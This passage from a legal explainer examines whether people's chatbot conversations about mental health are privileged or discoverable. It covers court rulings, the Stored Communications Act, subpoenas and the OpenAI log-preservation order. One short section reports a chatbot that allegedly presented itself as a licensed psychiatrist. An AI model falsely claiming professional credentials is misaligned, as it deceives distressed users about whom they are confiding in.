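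Rakoff separately considered the work-product doctrine, which he read as protecting lawyers' thinking. In his view, it covered material only if a lawyer or the lawyer's agent had prepared it or if it revealed the lawyer's strategy. Heppner had written his reports on his own initiative, and his lawyers conceded that the reports affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Another judge in the same court had earlier protected documents that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction, but that decision did not bind Rakoff, and he disagreed with it.

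### How Heppner applies to therapy

Rakoff's point that Claude is not a lawyer also applies to therapy, because a chatbot is not a licensed psychotherapist either. His remark about human relationships covers every recognised privilege, including the one between therapist and patient. Participants in the Therabot trial may have felt something like trust, but no licensing board could discipline the software for a breach of that trust. The remark was broader than the case required, though, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

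The reasoning on confidentiality applies to most consumer chatbots, since their terms usually allow similar uses of the data. It may have been weaker on Heppner's facts than the opinion suggests, because the policy Rakoff cited dated from February 2025, when Anthropic still trained its models on users' chats only if they opted in. However, Anthropic had the right to disclose users' data whether or not they opted in.

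The reasoning about purpose is less damaging to a privilege claim by someone in distress. Heppner said he wanted advice from his lawyers, whereas a person who describes panic attacks to a chatbot usually wants help from the chatbot and can more easily argue that this was their purpose. A notice that the app does not provide therapy would still count against them, as Claude's disclaimer counted against Heppner.

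A footnote in *Heppner* is also relevant to people who have a human therapist. Heppner's lawyers suggested that some of the documents contained privileged information they had given him. Rakoff responded that typing the information into Claude counted as disclosing it to an outsider, so Heppner had waived any privilege that covered it. On that reasoning, a patient who pastes a therapist's letter into ChatGPT might lose the privilege for the letter. Telling ChatGPT about panic attacks that the patient has also described to the therapist is different, because it repeats the facts without revealing what was said in the session.

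### Warner v. Gilbarco

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Detroit refused to make a plaintiff hand over her ChatGPT conversations. Sohyon Warner had sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation. She was representing herself after her relationship with her lawyers broke down, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, and described ChatGPT as a "drafting tool". Gilbarco had demanded all documents and information about her use of AI in the lawsuit.

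In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan denied the demand first because Gilbarco had filed its motion after the discovery deadline. His comments on AI were alternative reasons. He found that the information was irrelevant or, at best, marginally relevant and not worth the burden, and that work-product protection covered it because the federal rule on civil discovery protects material a party prepares for litigation, whether or not the party has a lawyer.

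Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti disagreed. A litigant normally loses attorney-client privilege by disclosing the communication to any outsider, but loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to obtain it. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background".

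In the same order, Patti required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. The employer, Gilbarco, had asked for the releases in the same late motion, but Patti granted that part anyway. Warner said that she had already signed releases for her former lawyer to pass on. Patti did not discuss therapist-patient privilege, which plaintiffs often lose when they make their own mental state part of a case. Gilbarco could therefore get the therapists' records but not Warner's exchanges with ChatGPT about her case.

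Other judges have since followed Patti on work product. A federal court in Colorado reached a similar conclusion about another self-represented plaintiff in *Morgan v. V2X* in March, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that the plaintiff had withheld. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he rejected the argument that a non-lawyer necessarily waives work-product protection by sharing information with ChatGPT.

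### Why work product does not protect someone seeking comfort

These rulings protect preparation for a lawsuit. *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* (The Employer Handbook, 2026) explains that a person without a lawyer can claim work product only when a lawsuit is a realistic prospect. The custody parent described the panic attacks and drinking a year before the dispute, to get through a bad month, so that conversation was not preparation for litigation.

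Work-product protection depends on a chat's purpose as well as its timing. Suppose that, on the same day during her lawsuit, Warner had asked ChatGPT to improve a court filing and then asked how to cope with the stress of suing her employer. The first exchange is work product under Patti's reasoning. Protection for the second is doubtful because she was not using it to prepare her case. A single long conversation could contain both, and a judge might have to read it and separate them, as judges do with letters that mix business and legal advice.

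The more someone confides in a chatbot, the more useful the transcript may be to a legal opponent. The Employer Handbook contrasts an employee who asks a chatbot what a hostile work environment is with one who describes how a supervisor cut her bonus on a particular date after she complained about pay. The second has created a dated account that the employer can compare with her later testimony. People who talk through their troubles usually give this kind of detail.

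Even when work-product protection applies, the other side in a civil case can obtain ordinary factual material by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Therapist-patient privilege in federal court has no such test, because the Supreme Court refused to let judges weigh the patient's privacy against an opponent's need.

Therapist-patient privilege requires a therapist, so calling chatbots "tools, not persons" does not help someone claiming that privilege. The description helped Warner because showing her notes to a tool did not disclose them to an opponent. But a person alone with a tool is not talking to a professional, and a chatbot would still have no licence even if it were something more than a tool.

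### Roth and Wexler's reading of existing law

Law professors Roth and Wexler (2026) argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Rakoff decided both parts of *Heppner* wrongly. They point out that attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with people who are not lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court protected a client's communications with an accountant who was helping the lawyer understand the client's affairs, comparing the accountant to an interpreter. The test under *Kovel* is whether the outsider was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client to consult the lawyer.

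Rakoff suggested that Claude might have qualified if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Roth and Wexler reply that courts have applied the test to helpers clients chose themselves. An interpreter the client brings along counts the same as one the lawyer hires. They would therefore protect some exchanges in which a client used a chatbot to organise facts or find words for a meeting with a lawyer, if the client could show that this was necessary. They would not protect every request for a second opinion.

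They also dispute the view that training on users' prompts always destroys confidentiality. They argue that confidentiality depends on whether clients took reasonable steps to keep a communication private, not whether it stayed perfectly secret, and that the law does not expect clients to study the technical fine print of an online service. That seems a fairer test than Rakoff's for people who had no practical reason to think anyone else would read their chats. It is less helpful to someone who saw a plain warning not to enter sensitive information and continued anyway.

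On work product, the text of the rules supports Roth and Wexler. The civil rule refers to material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", and the criminal rule on pretrial discovery covers documents made by the defendant. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), a law firm note, also describes the civil rule as about as clear as a rule can be. The precedents are less uniform, and Roth and Wexler acknowledge that the federal appeals court covering Texas has held that a client's own materials cannot be work product. Rakoff had also declined to apply the criminal rule for a reason specific to the case, because agents had seized the documents under a search warrant rather than asking for them in discovery.

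The professors concede that Heppner might have lost even under the test they prefer, because his exchanges with Claude may not have been necessary to his lawyers' work. They also reject the idea that a chatbot is merely a passive tool like an online document, because people use it to acquire expertise as well as to record their thoughts.

Roth and Wexler write about legal advice, and their argument would cover only some mental-health conversations. A patient who uses a chatbot to put a traumatic memory into words before a therapy appointment resembles the client they describe, who is preparing to see a lawyer. If courts applied something like *Kovel* to therapists, the patient would have a plausible claim to privilege. But when someone talks to a chatbot instead of a therapist, the chatbot isn't assisting a professional consultation, so the argument would exclude many of the people who rely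 on chatbots most.

### A chatbot that a therapist assigns and reads

Suppose a licensed psychotherapist asks a patient to describe each panic attack to a chatbot and reads the transcripts before every session. The messages are then part of the treatment. If the patient wrote the same entries in a notebook and gave it to the therapist, her lawyer could argue that they were confidential communications to the therapist. The lawyer could make the same argument about the transcripts because the therapist is still the intended reader, although the chatbot, unlike a notebook, asks follow-up questions.

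*Heppner* and *Warner* both support the patient's claim to privilege here, even though the judges disagreed. If the chatbot is a tool, it carries the patient's words to the therapist. If it is more like an assistant, the therapist has directed its use, as Judge Rakoff suggested a lawyer might. The federal rule proposed in 1972 would have preserved privilege when people taking part in treatment under the therapist's direction were present. Congress did not adopt it, but courts still consult it.

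The argument for privilege weakens as the therapist becomes less involved. A patient might spend hours at night telling the chatbot about matters the therapist never asked about, and the therapist might never read the transcripts. A judge could treat the entries the therapist assigned as privileged and the rest as conversations with software. The patient also has a better claim to confidentiality if a clinic supplies the chatbot under a HIPAA contract than if the therapist merely suggests trying ChatGPT at home.

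In the custody dispute, the parent's lawyer has a good argument that the transcript is privileged under the state's law if the parent's therapist recommended the clinic's chatbot and reads what patients write. The argument is much harder to make if the clinic merely offers the chatbot on its website and no clinician reads the conversations.

### A service that clinicians supervise

Some companies may advertise that licensed clinicians supervise their chatbot, which can mean very different things. A psychologist might read each user's conversations, set a treatment plan and change the chatbot's instructions for that person. Or a panel of psychologists might have helped design the product and now check a small sample of anonymous chats.

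In the first arrangement, the user may well be the psychologist's patient. Licensed professionals already work through supervised staff, and *Oleszko* shows that a court may protect conversations with an unlicensed counsellor when the service helps people reach treatment. In the second arrangement, no clinician knows the user exists. The psychologists' licences may make the product safer, but they do not create a relationship between any psychologist and the user.

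Many services probably fall between these examples, such as one where a clinician might see only the conversations that software flags as dangerous. A user whose messages led to a call from a licensed counsellor could probably claim the privilege for the call if the counsellor provided treatment, but would find it harder to claim for the months of chats beforehand. Users could not work out from a company's general claim of clinical supervision which of their messages a court might protect, and the Supreme Court gave predictability as its reason for rejecting a balancing test in *Jaffee*.

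### A chatbot that falsely claims a licence

Pennsylvania took enforcement action in 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a psychiatrist, according to Alston & Bird's *When AI Crosses the Line* (2026). People may confide in such a chatbot because they believe they are talking to a professional. In at least some places, the law already settles whether privilege applies when the impostor is human.

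The leading example for lawyers is *United States v. Boffa* (1981), in which a federal court in Delaware explained that attorney-client privilege still applies when a client reasonably but mistakenly believes that someone is a licensed lawyer. Section 1010 of California's Evidence Code similarly defines a psychotherapist to include a person whom the patient reasonably believes to be one of the professionals it lists, such as a psychiatrist, psychologist or clinical social worker. The 1972 federal proposal was narrower. It covered a reasonable belief that someone was authorised to practise medicine, but not a mistaken belief that someone was a licensed psychologist.

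A user who thought a human psychiatrist was typing would have the strongest claim. That user made the same mistake as the patient of a human impostor, and the reasons for the privilege apply equally, because the user spoke frankly in the belief that a doctor was listening. An on-screen notice that the character is an AI would make that belief harder to defend, as would hundreds of instant replies in the middle of the night.

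A user who knew that the psychiatrist was software but believed it had a licence would face another problem, because section 1010 refers to a "person". The user's lawyer could cite California's Evidence Code, which defines that word broadly enough to include a company, but the licences listed in section 1010 belong to individuals. A judge might also decide that no reasonable adult would believe a state had licensed a chatbot as a psychiatrist. That would be harsh on the user if the chatbot had repeatedly claimed to be licensed, and perhaps harder to justify if the user were 14.

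The user would also have to show an expectation of confidentiality. Under Roth and Wexler's reading, a user who reasonably relied on a chatbot's false promise of privacy could meet this requirement even if the privacy policy contradicted that promise, but under Rakoff's reading, the policy would probably defeat the claim.

The person who claims a privilege has to prove that it applies. A user deceived by a chatbot's claim to be licensed would therefore probably need to show the judge the transcript in private, including the message containing that claim.

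## Can an opponent in a lawsuit obtain the conversations?

An opponent can usually get the relevant parts of a chatbot conversation from the user. Privilege is unlikely to apply, so the ordinary rules of discovery determine how much the user must hand over. The opponent's lawyer can also subpoena the AI company, which stores the transcript, but a 1986 federal statute may prohibit the company from complying.

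### Demanding the conversation from the user

In federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers what is at stake, how much money is in dispute, which side has better access to the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs its likely benefit. The material need not be admissible at trial. Rule 34 lets one party require another to produce documents and electronic data in the other party's "possession, custody, or control". Many states have similar rules.

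A party can control data that someone else stores. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a pager company held the city's text messages, but the judge ordered the city to authorise their release because the city had a contractual right to request them. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Someone who can log in and export a chat history controls it, even if OpenAI stores it on its servers.

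Whether the conversations are relevant depends on the lawsuit. If a builder sues a customer over an unpaid invoice, what the customer told ChatGPT about her childhood has nothing to do with the case. If an employee seeks damages for depression that she blames on her supervisor, months of chats about her mood, marriage and sleep may help show what caused it.

Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence*, a law firm's guide for litigators, recommends first asking whether the other party discussed the incident, injuries or lawsuit with a chatbot, then requesting chats limited by topic and date. A party asked for their entire chatbot history will almost always object on grounds of privacy and burden. In California, where the state constitution protects privacy, courts must also weigh how serious the intrusion is against the requesting side's need for the chats.

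The guide also suggests a more unusual method, in which the lawyer drafts a prompt for the opponent to enter into their own chatbot. The prompt instructs the chatbot to search past conversations for terms such as "pain", "settlement" and "how should I answer", and to list each match with a date and summary. The method's main weakness is that a language model can miss conversations or misdescribe them, although the sample prompt includes an instruction not to invent anything. The summary is also a new document rather than a record of the original exchange, so an export of the chats would be better evidence.

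A user who ignores a proper request can expect a court order and then sanctions, which range from paying the other side's costs to losing the case.

### Sending a subpoena to the AI company

In federal court, Rule 45 lets a litigant subpoena documents from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit, and state courts have their own versions. OpenAI published instructions for civil subpoenas in April 2026. The company accepts subpoenas from the state court in Santa Clara County and the federal court for the Northern District of California, and a lawyer elsewhere can go through a California court. The subpoena should identify the account, preferably by email address, because the company may be unable to find it from a name or phone number.

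OpenAI also promises to notify users, where the law allows, before it discloses anything. The user can then ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. If a lawyer subpoenas data about an opponent in the lawsuit, OpenAI may object to producing anything until the lawyer has exhausted attempts to get the data from the opponent.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act may prevent an AI company from complying with a subpoena, even one that a lawyer has served correctly. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to limit when two kinds of online service may disclose users' communications. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service, such as online file storage, offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network.

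The Act generally forbids both classes to disclose the contents of users' stored communications. It makes exceptions for consent, emergencies and law-enforcement demands, among others, but courts have repeatedly held that it makes none for civil discovery. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), for example, a federal court in California ruled that the Act barred Facebook and MySpace from disclosing private messages in response to civil subpoenas. The Act does allow a service to give private litigants account records other than contents, such as the name on an account and when it was used.

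Law professor Rebecca Wexler has argued, against the usual reading of the Act, that criminal defendants must be able to subpoena users' content from social-media companies. Didwania (2023), in *A Response to Professor Rebecca Wexler's "Privacy as Privilege"*, objected that courts have long read the Act to bar such subpoenas. He warned that allowing defendants and other litigants to use them would expose the intimate communications of billions of people to discovery.

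In most civil cases the important exception is consent, because a judge can order a litigant to give it. K&L Gates' *AL Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012) reports that a federal court in Kansas let a subpoena to a plaintiff's email provider stand, partly because the court could order the plaintiff to consent. The defendants had agreed that the plaintiffs' lawyers would review the emails first.

The Act therefore gives limited protection to a user who is a party to the lawsuit, but it matters more when the user is not a party. For example, if a husband's lawyer wants to know what his wife's sister told a chatbot about the marriage, the Act may stop the AI company from disclosing the sister's conversations without her consent. The lawyer would have to subpoena the sister herself, and she could object.

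### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Whether a chatbot belongs to either class of service is unsettled. Pfefferkorn, who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (adapted from her March 2026 lecture) that AI companies belong to at least one class and perhaps both. She discusses government demands for data, but the same definitions determine what a company may give to a civil litigant.

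The first part of Pfefferkorn's argument, which concerns the messages, is strong. She argues that a prompt is a communication even though no human receives it, because courts have for more than 20 years treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although only a computer is at the other end. Judges have disagreed more about which of that data counts as "contents", but search queries and information typed into web forms have qualified. A prompt closely resembles a search query, and the chatbot's reply also conveys the substance of the exchange.

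Her evidence about the companies is weaker. She relies partly on other commentators and partly on a federal agent's application for a warrant to OpenAI, which cited the sections of the Act that cover both classes. She concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a panel also thought many chatbots probably belong to both classes, but they discussed the question only briefly.

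The Act protects communications held by a remote computing service only if the service holds them solely to store or process them and is not authorised to read them to provide any other service. OpenAI may use consumer chats to train its models unless the user opts out, so an opponent could argue that those chats fall outside this protection.

A litigant could also use the consent exception, which allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or of "an addressee or intended recipient" (quoted in eDiscovery Case of the Week's *Subpoenaing Cloud Data*). If OpenAI is the intended recipient of a prompt to ChatGPT, it could arguably consent to disclosure without asking the user. That result would be odd for a privacy statute, and a court might avoid it by deciding that the company carries and stores the conversation rather than taking part in it.

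*From Prompt to Production* found no reported decision on the question in spring 2026 but said courts would probably apply the Act. It cited *Frank v. Gaos*, a class action over Google's disclosure of search queries, as a sign that the law protects such queries. But the case settled, so it is weak evidence of how a court would rule.

In December 2026 a federal judge in California came closer to answering the question but did not settle it. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Survivors, families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, which asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations out of the public court file, citing the Stored Communications Act among other reasons. Corley refused because the defendants had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT" or to messages from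 Van Rootselaar's second account, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports.

In that dispute, OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, and Corley found that it had failed to do so. She did not rule that the Act excludes chatbots, so another company with a fuller argument could still persuade a different judge that the Act applies. But the order gives users less reason to assume that the Act protects their chats.

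### The subpoena in Alpha Tech Lending v. Recchio

A New York judge cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI in June 2026, but for a reason unrelated to the Stored Communications Act. Alpha Tech Lending, its founder and others had sued John Recchio, the company's former president, over a competing business. Recchio represented himself and used AI to prepare his case. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies behind his court filings, and for any others that mentioned the plaintiffs or the claims in the lawsuit.

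Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena in *Assini v Hayward* (2026). New York's rules of civil procedure give a conditional privilege to material prepared solely in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can overcome this privilege in much the same way as federal work-product protection. Fischer followed the Colorado ruling in *Morgan v. V2X*, which had protected another self-represented litigant's use of AI, and distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case. She did not mention the Stored Communications Act.

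Like the earlier work-product rulings, Fischer's decision covers only preparation for a lawsuit. The subpoena asked for every prompt that mentioned the plaintiffs, which could have included some that Recchio wrote for business or personal reasons. Fischer gave only brief reasons and did not explain why all of the prompts met the "solely" requirement. The Supreme Court of Nassau County is a trial court despite its name, so other judges do not have to follow the decision. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs intend to appeal.

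### How patients lose the privilege by suing

A patient who confides in a licensed therapist starts with more protection, but may lose it by suing over emotional harm. Lawyers call this at-issue waiver. If a plaintiff seeks compensation for depression, the defendant can argue that it would be unfair to let her describe the illness while withholding records that might show another cause. Federal courts disagree about when a plaintiff waives the protection. Some find a waiver in any claim for emotional distress. Others find one only if the plaintiff claims something more serious than ordinary upset, and still others only if she relies on what she and her therapist discussed.

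In *Brown v. Trovato* (2024), Marissa Brown sued Richard Trovato in federal court in New York, alleging that he had raped her in 2007 and caused her lasting emotional harm. He denied it and asked for the records of her current therapist, a licensed social worker. New York law normally protects such records. Brown conceded that she had put her mental state at issue but argued that Trovato did not need the records. As an alternative, she offered to redact passages about unrelated matters, such as her marriage.

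Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker ordered Brown to produce the redacted version. Trovato could see the parts about emotional harm from the alleged rape, but nothing about Brown's other troubles. He was representing himself, so he would read the records personally. Parker acknowledged that this was unusual but thought that withholding relevant records would hamper his defence.

A waiver of privilege can expose a patient's mental-health records and their therapist's testimony. In *G.A. v Archdiocese of N.Y.* (2026), a woman who alleged that a teacher had sexually abused her when she was a student produced over 1,000 pages of mental-health records. She accepted that she had waived her privilege by putting her mental condition in issue. A New York judge also allowed one of the defendants to question her psychologist under oath about therapy sessions that the teacher had attended.

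The privilege belongs to the patient, so a therapist may not be able to prevent disclosure if the patient does not object. In *Ian McLaughlin v. Lily Chin* (2025), a therapist in Louisiana had produced his clinical notes but resisted a subpoena for his therapy notes. His patient, the plaintiff, did not oppose the subpoena, and a federal court ordered the therapist to comply.

Conversations with a consumer chatbot are probably not privileged. When a plaintiff's claim for emotional harm waives the privilege for their therapist's records, it also makes their chatbot transcripts relevant, so they may have to produce both.

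### The Talkspace messages

Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court* describes how much a written transcript can reveal, even when the therapist is human. AdventHealth, a hospital system, dismissed the nurse practitioner Jennifer Kamrass in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. It had given its staff access to Talkspace, an app where customers mainly text with licensed therapists. Kamrass used it to talk to a psychologist about supporting her family and finding another job so close to giving birth. Her worries included her marriage, finances and self-esteem.

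Kamrass sued AdventHealth for pregnancy discrimination, and her therapist, a psychologist, agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers then subpoenaed her Talkspace records and obtained a transcript of every word she had typed to the therapist. In *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, a podcast interview with Hepburn, the reporter Annie Gilbertson said that the therapist's pretrial questioning under oath took a whole day. The therapist told Proof News that she was shocked by how much the lawyers had. AdventHealth won because the judge found too little support for the discrimination claim.

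Talkspace denied producing the transcript. Its chief legal officer told Proof News that only Kamrass could access and disclose the records at the time of the subpoena. Gilbertson compared this to a bank customer having to log in and supply her own statements. If the company is right, the messages reached AdventHealth through the patient's account, and a law that restrained only Talkspace would not have protected them.

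The reporting does not explain why therapist-patient privilege did not prevent disclosure in this case, but a patient who calls her therapist as a witness will usually struggle to keep their conversations on related subjects private. After a conventional session, a therapist might note only that they worked on coping skills and used a particular technique, but in this case AdventHealth's lawyers could read what Kamrass herself had written about her marriage.

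Losing the privilege exposes more of what the patient said when therapy takes place in writing. A therapist who testifies about an unrecorded session can report only what she remembers, and the patient can dispute her account. Written therapy and chatbot conversations both leave a transcript, which is hard to dispute and lets a lawyer quote one sentence from months of messages.

### What a judge can do short of refusing disclosure

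A judge who thinks an opponent is entitled to some of the conversations can still limit what is disclosed. The simplest way is to narrow the request, for example to six months of messages instead of five years. The judge can also let the user's lawyer redact unrelated passages, as in *Brown*. Redaction is harder with chatbot conversations because a user may move from a work problem to a divorce and back within one paragraph.

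If the parties disagree about what is relevant, a judge can read the messages privately before deciding. This works well for a few pages of notes but less well for thousands of messages, so the user's lawyer could make the first selection and the judge could review only the disputed passages.

Protective orders can also limit who sees the material. Parker barred Trovato from using Brown's records outside the case or showing them to anyone except a lawyer he hired to represent him. A stricter order lets only lawyers see the material, but Parker rejected that option because Trovato could not then have used the records at a deposition or trial.

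Judges can also order a company to remove identifying details, as in the copyright litigation involving 20 million ChatGPT logs that Lee (2026) describes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. Removing these details helps strangers whose chats are part of a large sample, but not a litigant, because the opponent already knows whose messages they are.

Material kept confidential during discovery may become public once someone files it in court, because the public has a right to see most court records. To keep filed material sealed in the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI had to give compelling reasons that outweighed that right. Judge Corley allowed the parties to conceal instructions for making weapons and, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), a name in the province's complaint. She refused to conceal sexual content involving a user who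 had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she considered ChatGPT's responses to that user a central issue in the cases.

At trial, a judge can exclude a conversation that an opponent has already read. Federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, and most states have a similar rule. The hearsay rule is less helpful because it generally does not stop an opponent from using a party's own statements against them. Even if the judge keeps the messages from the jury, the opponent's lawyer may have already used them in settlement negotiations.

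### What happens in the custody dispute

The parent who told a therapist, a clinic's chatbot and a consumer chatbot about panic attacks and heavy drinking now needs a ruling on all three records. The family court will apply its state's law, and the results could differ considerably.

The therapist's notes have the best protection. The parent did not sue anyone for emotional harm, the other parent raised the drinking, and many courts do not treat a request for custody as an automatic waiver. New Jersey's highest court held in *Kinsella v. Kinsella* (1997) that judges should normally rely on other evidence, including independent psychological evaluations, before they consider piercing the privilege. Massachusetts gives judges more freedom by statute. A judge there may order disclosure after a private hearing if the therapist has significant evidence about a parent's ability to care for the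 child and the child's welfare matters more than protecting the therapeutic relationship.

In a state with a rule like New Jersey's, the notes will probably stay out of the case. That could change if the parent asks the therapist to testify that treatment is going well, because the other side would have a strong argument for seeing the notes that opinion is based on.

The ruling on the clinic's chatbot depends on whether the therapist assigned the entries and read them. If she did, the judge may protect the transcript as well as the notes. If no clinician read the transcript, the judge will probably order disclosure of the relevant parts.

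The clinic would still have to follow HIPAA's disclosure procedure, and some states add their own requirements. Florida requires that a patient receive notice of a subpoena for their medical information, according to Carlton Fields' *Seeking Clarity on Medical Privacy in Fla. Class Actions*. But the other parent's lawyer might not need to involve the clinic. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records, so a court could find that the parent controls the transcript and must produce it.

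The parent will probably have to hand over the relevant parts of the conversation with the consumer chatbot. The conversation took place a year before the custody case, so *Recchio* does not help the parent, who can also export it from the account. A subpoena to the AI company would raise the unsettled question about the Stored Communications Act, but the other side has little reason to send one if the parent complies.

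The parent's lawyer should therefore concentrate on limiting disclosure. A reasonable order might cover only messages from the months in dispute about drinking, panic attacks and care of the child, with unrelated passages removed, and forbid the other parent to share them. Excluding the messages from evidence may help less than it would in a jury trial, because a judge usually decides custody and may already have read them to rule on the objection.

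The other parent's lawyer can then compare the transcript with the parent's testimony. If the parent claims to have drunk only occasionally, a dated message describing nightly drinking would be damaging. The parent's own lawyer can point out that the same messages show the parent recognised a problem and was looking for help.

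## Can a court order deleted conversations to be kept?

A US court can order an AI company to keep conversations that its users have deleted. In 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to do this for most ChatGPT users, and the order lasted about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the conversations (called "preservation" in law) but did not have to show them to anyone. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations (called "production") after removing names and similar details.

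### The duty to preserve evidence

Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it, even if no one has sued yet and no court has ordered it. A company that normally deletes emails after 90 days must stop deleting the relevant ones, as a federal court in Manhattan explained in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003). Lawyers call this a litigation hold or legal hold.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires only "reasonable steps" to preserve electronic data, and the official notes make proportionality a factor in deciding what is reasonable. If a party fails to take those steps and loses data that it cannot replace, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

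Users also have a duty to preserve evidence. The parent in the custody dispute was free to delete the messages about drinking before a custody case was foreseeable. Once the parents had separated and a case was foreseeable, deleting the messages could have led to sanctions, and the judge might have held the deletion against the parent more than the drinking.

An AI company generally has no duty to keep a user's chats for a lawsuit between other people unless it receives a subpoena or court order. But OpenAI was the defendant in the copyright litigation, and its users' conversations were evidence against it.

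### The order of 13 May 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors brought similar cases. The news organisations allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for users. They wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations, which the court calls output logs, to find out how often it does so.

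In January 2025 the news organisations asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in their litigation with OpenAI, to make the company keep every log. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to either. The news organisations renewed their request in May, with figures suggesting that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

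On 15 May OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations. She refused the next day. In her second *Order* (2025), she repeated a hypothetical from January in which a user gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did that, the remaining conversations would understate the copying.

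OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on 3 June. It argued that the news organisations had no evidence that ordinary users obtained articles this way, let alone deleted chats to hide it. It added that, by the news organisations' own estimate, at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. It also denied their accusation that it had destroyed data in response to the litigation, and complained that Wang had issued the order before OpenAI could reply. Someone outside the case tried to join it, objecting that the order intruded on people with no stake in the lawsuit, but Wang denied the motion on procedural grounds.

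Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible, but the order also covered people who delete chats because they are ashamed of them or afraid that a partner will read them. OpenAI said at the time that it could not search its stored logs for particular content, which made a narrower order difficult to write.

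### Whose conversations OpenAI had to keep

The order covered consumer accounts and many of the apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Those apps send messages to OpenAI through its application programming interface (API), so people may use them without knowing that OpenAI is involved. The table is based on OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), which also gives the company's usual deletion terms.

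| Product | Usual terms | Under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | OpenAI erases deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats; OpenAI erases deleted ones within 30 days | No |
| API | OpenAI removes messages and replies from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
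| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never stores messages or replies | No |

The exemptions depended on the product and the customer's contract, not on what people had typed. If a company sold an anxiety chatbot built on the ordinary API, OpenAI could not delete its copies of the users' messages on the usual schedule. If the company had arranged zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no copies to keep.

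At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to reassure users. She repeated that their data would not become public and described the order as "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

### How the order ended

The two sides negotiated an end to the order, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep newly deleted conversations as of 26 September. The duty continued only for accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations had listed, most of them apparently news sites.

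Under the agreement, OpenAI must still keep the conversations it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement sets no date for erasing the rest. If a woman in Ohio deleted a chat about suicidal thoughts in June 2025, OpenAI probably still has a copy.

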